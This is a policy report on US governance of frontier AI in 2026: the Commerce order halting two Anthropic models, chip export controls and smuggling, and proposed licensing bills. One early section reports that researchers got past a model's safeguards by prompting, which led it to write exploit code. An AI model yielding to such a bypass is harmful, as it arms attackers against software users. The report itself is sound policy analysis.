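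## Can a government stop a company from releasing a model?

The US government has done so once, in June 2026, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models three days after their release. Anthropic obeyed within hours, before any court had considered the order, and its public model stayed offline for 18 days. Some observers concluded that the government could now shut down any model it disliked, while others concluded that it could not keep a model offline for long.

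### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that defend computer networks. In April, Anthropic had shown an earlier Mythos model only to selected companies and institutions, warning that the model's ability to find software flaws made a wider release too risky.

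At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

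The order did not cover American users, who lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. A company that risks prosecution for each mistake will often do more than an order requires, so an order that is hard to follow precisely can affect people it does not cover.

### What set it off

Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly described the research to officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

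Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said assessing models was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

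Amazon's part in this is surprising because its stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to keep quiet about the company's faults. The episode resembles peer enforcement, because a supplier detected the problem and the state threatened the punishment. But Amazon's motive is unclear. According to Gizmodo, the flaws Fable 5 found were in Amazon's own security software, and a company worried about its own products may not report a danger that threatens only other people.

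David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the administration's side. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). In his view, the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

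Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

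The company had an obvious interest in playing the finding down. Still, it named the models it had tested, while the officials' public statements were much less specific. The best argument for urgency would be that someone hostile was already using the bypass. Officials reportedly suspected a China-linked group, but nobody has confirmed this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised China with it.

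### How the models came back

Anthropic's negotiators included co-founder Tom Brown, who met Lutnick in Washington. Amodei, whom several of the president's allies disliked, stayed in the background. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that his absence helped reduce friction. On 26 June the Commerce Department let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

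In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It also published more detailed commitments to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. The classifier blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

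The government's immediate gain in safety looks modest. Anthropic had already worked with it on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so part of the deal put existing practice in writing. Anthropic also says that government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose supposed weakness had led to the halt, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

The government's larger gain was more control over future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, points out that he set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal.

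### Was the order lawful?

BIS can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually needs. BIS had regularly used these "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to users from allied countries as well.

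Using a model probably doesn't count as an export either. Under American law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 types a prompt and receives an answer without ever seeing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is not a release. BIS has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote use, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

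The government could argue that access to a model gradually gives the technology away, because a rival can send it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay argues that this is a stretch, since the export rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude ready-to-run software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests another defence, that any answers that would help to build cyber weapons might themselves be controlled technology. He considers the order's legal basis plausible, at least on its face, but says that a blanket ban would make sense only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which is the point in dispute.

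A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June. Anthropic negotiated instead, and the controls ended a week later. A legally doubtful order can therefore work if its target would lose more by waiting for a court to rule than by making a deal.

### What the courts did in the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had already fought the same administration in court. In contract talks with the Pentagon, it had refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic filed two lawsuits, alleging illegal retaliation.

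The courts disagreed. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked both the label and the president's order. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand a company a saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). In the other case, a federal appeals court in Washington declined on 8 April to suspend the Pentagon's declaration, though it expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm and promised to move quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

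According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the combined effect was that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its contracts and defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work. Contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and other federal agencies could keep buying it.

In late August, Lin ruled that the label was unlawful. In her 59-page decision, quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she observed that the Pentagon had continued to pursue work with Anthropic after applying the label, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, insisted afterwards that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", perhaps because the appeals court had refused to intervene. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything, and by June it had already completed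 about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers.

Losing the Pentagon as a customer did not stop Anthropic from releasing models, and investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, during the dispute. The export controls, however, cut off every customer at once. That is probably why Anthropic fought the Pentagon for months but settled over the export controls in under three weeks.

### Could the government have kept the models offline?

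The June order is good evidence that the US government can halt a model within hours, although it helped that Anthropic is an American company and runs its models on computers that it or its cloud providers control. Anthropic could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

The evidence that the halt was unsustainable is more mixed. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 21*, a commentary from the week of the order, compared the order with the failed encryption controls of the 1990s and predicted that a quick return would prove that the state could not keep the power it had claimed. He also summarised the economist Tyler Cowen's reasons for doubting that the ban could last. Cowen argued that foreigners could hire Americans or fake their credentials, that American AI companies depend on foreign staff, and that Chinese open-weight models would keep improving anyway. The difficulty of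 checking nationality did not matter at first, because Anthropic shut out everybody.

Cowen also pointed to harms that would have grown with time. The ban took a useful tool away from American cybersecurity staff. It alarmed European leaders, and Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption. Within a day, the Chinese company Zhipu released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download. A long ban on a leading American model could also have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry, and Rozenshtein thought this risk gave the government a reason to settle.

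Anthropic was probably under more pressure to settle than the government. It had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, and few investors would want shares in a company whose main product the government could ban at any time. The terms of the settlement also suggest that Anthropic was in more of a hurry, because it made new commitments and accepted the threat of another ban, while the government could take back anything it gave up.

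Legal action did not end the halt either. In the Pentagon dispute, Lin's temporary order came roughly a month after the label, and her final ruling did not come until August. A challenge to the export controls at the same speed would have come too late to shorten an 18-day halt, and judges might have been slower to intervene where the government claimed a threat to national security. The courts could plausibly have stopped a six-month ban, but they are a weak defence against a three-week one, which can still be expensive in this industry.

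A more serious weakness was the lack of an agreed standard, so nobody could say in advance what Anthropic had to fix, or how well. Anthropic argued that treating every narrow bypass this way would halt nearly all new releases by frontier developers, since no company knows how to make a model fully resistant. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, so the June order restricted one company while its competitors kept selling. Applying the same test to all of them would probably have united the industry in opposition, which is the risk Khan sees in reform packages.

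The government used the power selectively, which also made its purpose unclear. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Dean Ball, who had worked in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on one company or an extreme form of security policy. If companies think punishment depends on their relations with the White House, they have more reason to improve those relations than their safeguards.

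Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. It would score how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the method works for, how little effort it takes and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first measure. The scale could make future orders more predictable, but the companies writing it are subject to those orders.

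### Voluntary reviews with a threat behind them

Ten days before the halt, Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out compulsory licences for AI models. He had been due to sign a draft on 21 May but cancelled a few hours before, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from a lobbying firm, describes the final version as scaled back, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two versions nearly identical.

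*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a review in stages. Officials first measure a model's hacking ability with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The period ends when those partners get the model, not at public release as news reports often say, so the public may wait longer.

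The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might never qualify for review. The framework also leaves out open-weight models for now, as administration advisers told companies at a White House meeting in August.

Officials soon went further than the order required. In late June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI said publicly that this should not become the long-term default (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*), but it complied, having just seen the Commerce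 Department shut down its main rival's best models.

Because the review was voluntary, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the result a soft compliance system, in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, Yicai).

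Nobody outside a small group can check how the reviews work. The White House announced in August that the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). More than ten companies sent representatives to discuss it on 4 August. Three senior officials were sharing the lead, and no single agency was in charge. Five Democratic senators wrote to ask what standards the administration was using. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

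Officials have good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because developers could otherwise train models to pass them. Keeping the procedure secret is harder to justify. If rival companies, customers and insurers have never read a rule, they cannot press a developer to follow it or object when officials let a favoured company skip it. Enforcement therefore depends almost entirely on the administration's willingness to threaten developers.

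### Three bills to put the power into law

Congress could authorize the government to block models, so that it would not have to stretch export law to do so. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under discussion in early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

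| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the model | How the government can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats, and Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or outside use | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
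| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act would be the easiest to enforce against a reluctant government as well as a reluctant company. If an official does nothing, a licensing system keeps the model off the market, while a system that requires an order to block a model lets it through. This default matters a great deal because companies pressure officials at the moment of decision. But a slow or frightened regulator could hold back harmless models, and large companies would cope with the delay better than small ones.

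The FRONTIER Act seems the weakest because a power to block dangerous models is hard to use without a binding standard for what is too dangerous, as the argument over Fable 5 showed. A company would say its model was no worse than others already on sale, and the regulator would have no settled answer.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, when a halt does less damage to customers and perhaps meets less resistance. But the government would have to compete with the companies that build frontier models to hire people able to judge them. The bill would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew, which is much harder to check than a release.

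Hashim and colleagues see timing as the bill's main defect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. At its recent rate of growth, the world's AI computing power would increase about sixfold in that time. During those 18 months, the office that sent Anthropic the June letter would have a firmer legal basis for halting models but few of the new standards to guide it.

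None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which may reduce their support. OpenAI wants federal rules to replace the states' separate ones. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that an earlier Senate draft combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. In Khan's terms, the override would have compensated the companies for accepting a rule that hurt them. Without an override, they have less reason to accept the three bills.

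Even companies that ask for regulation may prefer a weak version. In June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it already was.

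A clear statute would take away some of the freedom that made the June order so quick, and would probably give companies criteria to cite and decisions to appeal against. In return, the government could apply the rule to several companies at once and defend it in court for longer than a few weeks. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor. The bills would also need the signature of the president, who has stated in writing that he rules out mandatory licensing, although he practises something close to it.

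## Do export controls on AI chips hold?

American limits on selling AI chips to China are the oldest major rule on compute, so they are the longest test of whether such a rule can work. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, has enforced them since October 2022. The limits have probably kept out most of the chips Chinese companies wanted. But smugglers have probably brought in hundreds of thousands, and BIS has approved the sale of hundreds of thousands more.

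### From a near-ban to licensed sales

Exporters need a licence to send China any chip above a set performance level. BIS has several times changed both that level and how readily it grants licences.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips and normally refuses them |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits and extends them to more chips |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits |
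| July 2025 | The administration lets H20 sales resume |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of the much stronger H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for five more countries, and for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

President Trump had agreed to the H200 sales in December 2025, in exchange for a 25 per cent payment to the government. The January rule also covered a comparable chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), sellers had to show that the exports would not leave American customers short, that the Chinese buyers screened their own customers, and that an independent tester in the United States had checked the chips.

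In November, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licence records showing that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The records, dated May 2026, list the chips as approved but not shipped. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

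Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent restricted chips legally in data centres outside China. A new rule requires a licence for chips in any data centre that provides substantial computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is about 760 H100s, converted from the official measure in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many buyers with American parent companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

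### How many chips leak?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the high end, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It first listed the chips that, according to indictments and press investigations, had left the legal supply chain. It reduced the total to account for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. This last adjustment affects the result most. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a guess that draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. This gave a median of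 about 530,000.

The other method starts inside China, where selling smuggled chips is legal and dealers advertise for customers. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers that journalists had found by the number of chips a dealer might sell in a year, then added a share for buyers who bypass dealers. The result was about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI then averaged simulated results from the two methods to get its final estimate.

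Two cases account for about 250,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100 equivalents on the first list. One involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and the other Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. No court has found that either diverted the chips, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

Other estimates are lower, but the ranges overlap. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. The overlap is only weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its count of dealers. There is much stronger evidence that large-scale smuggling exists. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more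 than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in about three months of 2025, while the H20 ban was in force.

### Catching and punishing smugglers

BIS is small for the range of exports it controls, which runs from machine tools to missile parts. Its budget was about $191 million a year in 2024 and 2025, and as of 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Prosecutors value the servers in the Supermicro case at $2.5 billion, about 13 times the bureau's annual budget.

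Enforcement has become more active. The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) jointly reported that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. In March 2026 the authorities arrested Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two colleagues, whom they accuse of sending servers to China through intermediaries and deceiving auditors. Days later they arrested three people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. The Supermicro indictment shows how hard it is to follow chips to their destination. It specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, although prosecutors appear to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the case did.

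In the 12 months to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China, according to Fortune (2026). More than half came from Applied Materials, which paid $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million worth of chipmaking equipment. These sums are large for BIS, but they are mostly for equipment and design software, so they are weak evidence of whether chip smugglers expect to be penalized.

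In one case on Epoch AI's list, servers worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million, a gain of about $53 million. If the chance of detection is one in four and punishment always follows, the penalty would have to exceed roughly $212 million for such a sale to lose money on average. That is over four times the servers' original price, whereas Applied Materials paid a penalty of twice the value of its shipments. Smugglers have other costs, and the threat of prison deters people whom a fine would not. But many of the buyers and brokers live where American prosecutors can't easily reach them, so they are unlikely to be punished even if they are detected.

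### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed started in 2023 and bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 of them, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to a Bloomberg investigation. Nvidia's inspections found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an inquiry in 2024. The department says its investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That same month, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

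Nvidia presents the June halt as voluntary. In a statement to the Financial Times, quoted by Gioino (2026) in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, the company said BIS had neither blacklisted Megaspeed nor sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence. If that is true, a supplier cut off a suspect customer before the law required it, which is roughly how peer enforcement should work, though only after investigators had asked to see its records.

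Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave Congress a different date for the block, testifying that he had ordered it in October 2025, according to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. Teter also indicated that Nvidia might not have told the server makers that distribute its chips in Southeast Asia about the block, in which case Megaspeed could have kept buying from them. Nobody has publicly reconciled the two dates, and four more months of sales could have been worth a great deal.

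Accounts also differ on why the Commerce Department's inquiry stopped. The New York Times reported that it halted after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). EconoTimes reported that the department paused it at the Justice Department's request (*U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*, 2026). Teter confirmed that he had spoken to Kessler and to enforcement officials about Megaspeed, but said the officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about a live investigation. Both accounts could be true, since Commerce routinely hands cases to prosecutors and a phone call from a powerful company can still affect how fast that happens.

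Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spent more than 11 hours in a closed interview with House members on 1 December and testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He is not related to Alice Huang, but his relationship with her, and American suspicions that she spied for China, had turned the case into a scandal. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He now accepted that smugglers were sending computers with Nvidia chips to China, but said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not done so. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes his explanation at the Senate session that Nvidia sells to computer makers, whose customers are "not my customers".

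No one has proved that Megaspeed diverted chips. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* that Blackwell chips, from the generation after the H200, turned up in late November at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. A Justice Department official said on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or its chief executive.

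On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence for American goods. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not allege that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed is the most telling part of the case, and a larger staff at BIS would not have prevented it. Detection worked, since BIS suspected the company in 2024 and visited it in June 2025. Blacklisting took another 17 months, though it requires only a risk of diversion, and it came within weeks of the scandal. Prosecutors may have had good reasons to ask for a delay, because a blacklisting alerts suspects, who can then destroy evidence. But if that was the reason, it is odd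 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not acting sooner.

### Who wants the controls enforced?

Nvidia is paid when its chips leave for Singapore, wherever they go next. Under strict enforcement, it loses the sale, has to check its customers and, in the long run, loses a place in the Chinese market. Huang told senators that older American chips should be free to compete abroad if the government permits it. The lost sales matter less during a shortage, because other customers will buy the chips that Megaspeed would have bought. Nvidia probably cares more about keeping legal sales to China than about protecting smugglers, and an embarrassing smuggling case threatens those sales.

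The US government wants to keep its lead over China, but the 25 per cent payment also gives it a share in every legal sale. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 licences faster. According to the committee's summary of Teter's testimony, Kessler also sent him draft security conditions for the sales in early 2026. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, collected their edits, and presented their position on a call with several government agencies. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but it is unusual for the seller to speak for the foreign buyers whom a security rule is supposed to restrain. It is unclear whether the edits weakened the final conditions.

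American AI companies have more reason to want strict controls, which leave them more chips and hold back their Chinese rivals. But most depend on Nvidia for scarce chips, so they risk a lot by accusing it of carelessness. The controls also benefit Huawei by protecting it from Nvidia's competition in China.

Singapore and Malaysia earn investment from data centres and gain little from policing American rules. Singapore has still joined the BIS inspection and opened its own investigation of Alice Huang. The controls now matter more to both countries, because the November rule requires a licence for every local company without an American parent. Smuggling therefore hurts honest data-centre owners, which gives them a reason to report it. They may also decide that Chinese chips are less trouble.

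Congress supplied much of the pressure in late 2026. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, demanded Commerce's records on Nvidia and Megaspeed, and the committee authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, attacked both Nvidia and the administration for letting chips go to China. In its press release for the new rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules, so Commerce had probably lost some control of the policy.

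Congress can expose officials who fail to act, but it cannot inspect a data centre or prosecute a smuggler. Its attention may also fade, while Nvidia keeps its access to the White House. During Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's brief absence from his job over the scandal, President Trump phoned him twice, and Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. Trump wrote during the Senate hearing that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise", and Huang should carry on if it found nothing important (PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026).

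### China's counter-pressure

China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that carmakers, arms manufacturers and chip-equipment makers need. In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, it began to require export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Several foreign carmakers had to pause production. When the United States let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China that July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal over magnets.

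The same thing happened on a larger scale that autumn. In September BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it, which would have made it harder to evade the controls through subsidiaries. China responded in October with much wider rare-earth controls, showing that it could make enforcement expensive for industries with no stake in AI chips. A month later both governments suspended their new measures for a year. Tariffs and other disputes were part of the same bargain, so the rare-earth controls may not fully explain why the United States suspended its rule.

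China also restricts purchases of the chips that the United States allows it to buy. It limited imports of the H20 after the American ban ended. It approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026, and most of each company's American-licensed allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, has to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). The Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips so that a future American ban would hurt less. Low legal sales in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that American controls work, because China's own limits also reduced those sales.

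### Do leaky controls still work?

The best case for the controls comes from comparing smuggling with what Chinese companies would have bought without them. The 3.4 million chips in the licence applications are about five times Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025. Some applications were surely inflated, since companies that expect partial approval ask for more than they need. Even so, the black market cannot replace open trade on this scale. Buyers also pay more there. In the two cases where Epoch AI gives both prices, smuggled servers sold for 28 per cent and 106 per cent more than the manufacturer charged. Many dealers sell a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time, while a frontier developer wants tens of thousands in one place.

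Critics can answer that the leak is large enough to matter. The 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents match what xAI had at the end of 2025, and they don't include the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. Senators have cited estimates that China's best AI is only six to nine months behind America's. That gap doesn't settle the argument, because Chinese developers also learn from published research and American models, and there might be no gap if they could buy chips freely.

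A more damaging objection is that the US government can undo the controls faster than smugglers can. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 879,000 chips that BIS approved for export to China in six months have more computing power than the median estimate for all chips smuggled there through 2025. If China had let its companies import all of them, legal sales would have undermined the controls' original purpose more than smuggling had.

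The controls look partly enforced and widely evaded, but still useful for slowing down a whole country, since each chip that fails to arrive helps. They would be a poor way to keep a dangerous capability from everyone, because a single well-supplied evader could still develop it. A limit on the largest training runs falls between these two aims. To break it, an evader would have to gather tens of thousands of smuggled chips, power them and run them for months without anyone noticing.

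## Can limits on training be enforced through cloud companies and hardware?

Export controls keep chips from reaching a buyer, but a limit on training must bind companies that already own or rent the chips, months before the public sees a model. The mildest version requires a company to report its largest training runs. Stricter ones cap the computing power it may use, limit how fast its models improve, or ban certain kinds of AI. A government could probably enforce a reporting duty now and, with more effort, a cap on compute. Limits on a model's abilities are much harder to enforce, because cloud bills and electricity meters don't show what it can do.

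### Counting operations

Sastry and colleagues describe compute as detectable, because large training runs are hard to hide; excludable and concentrated, because a few suppliers can refuse to deliver the chips; and quantifiable, because engineers can count the operations a chip performs. A rule about training depends more on detection and counting, since excludability and concentration mainly help a government that wants to keep chips away from somebody.

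Most such rules set a threshold in training operations, the additions and multiplications that computers perform while training a model. A common rule of thumb puts the total at

6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model above 10²⁵ poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Llama 3.1 passes the threshold nearly four times over.

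Fixed thresholds go out of date quickly. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in 20 months. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need about a month to reach the EU threshold. The chips that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could reach it in about four hours if they all trained one model. The EU's AI Act allows the threshold to be updated but contains no formula for doing so.

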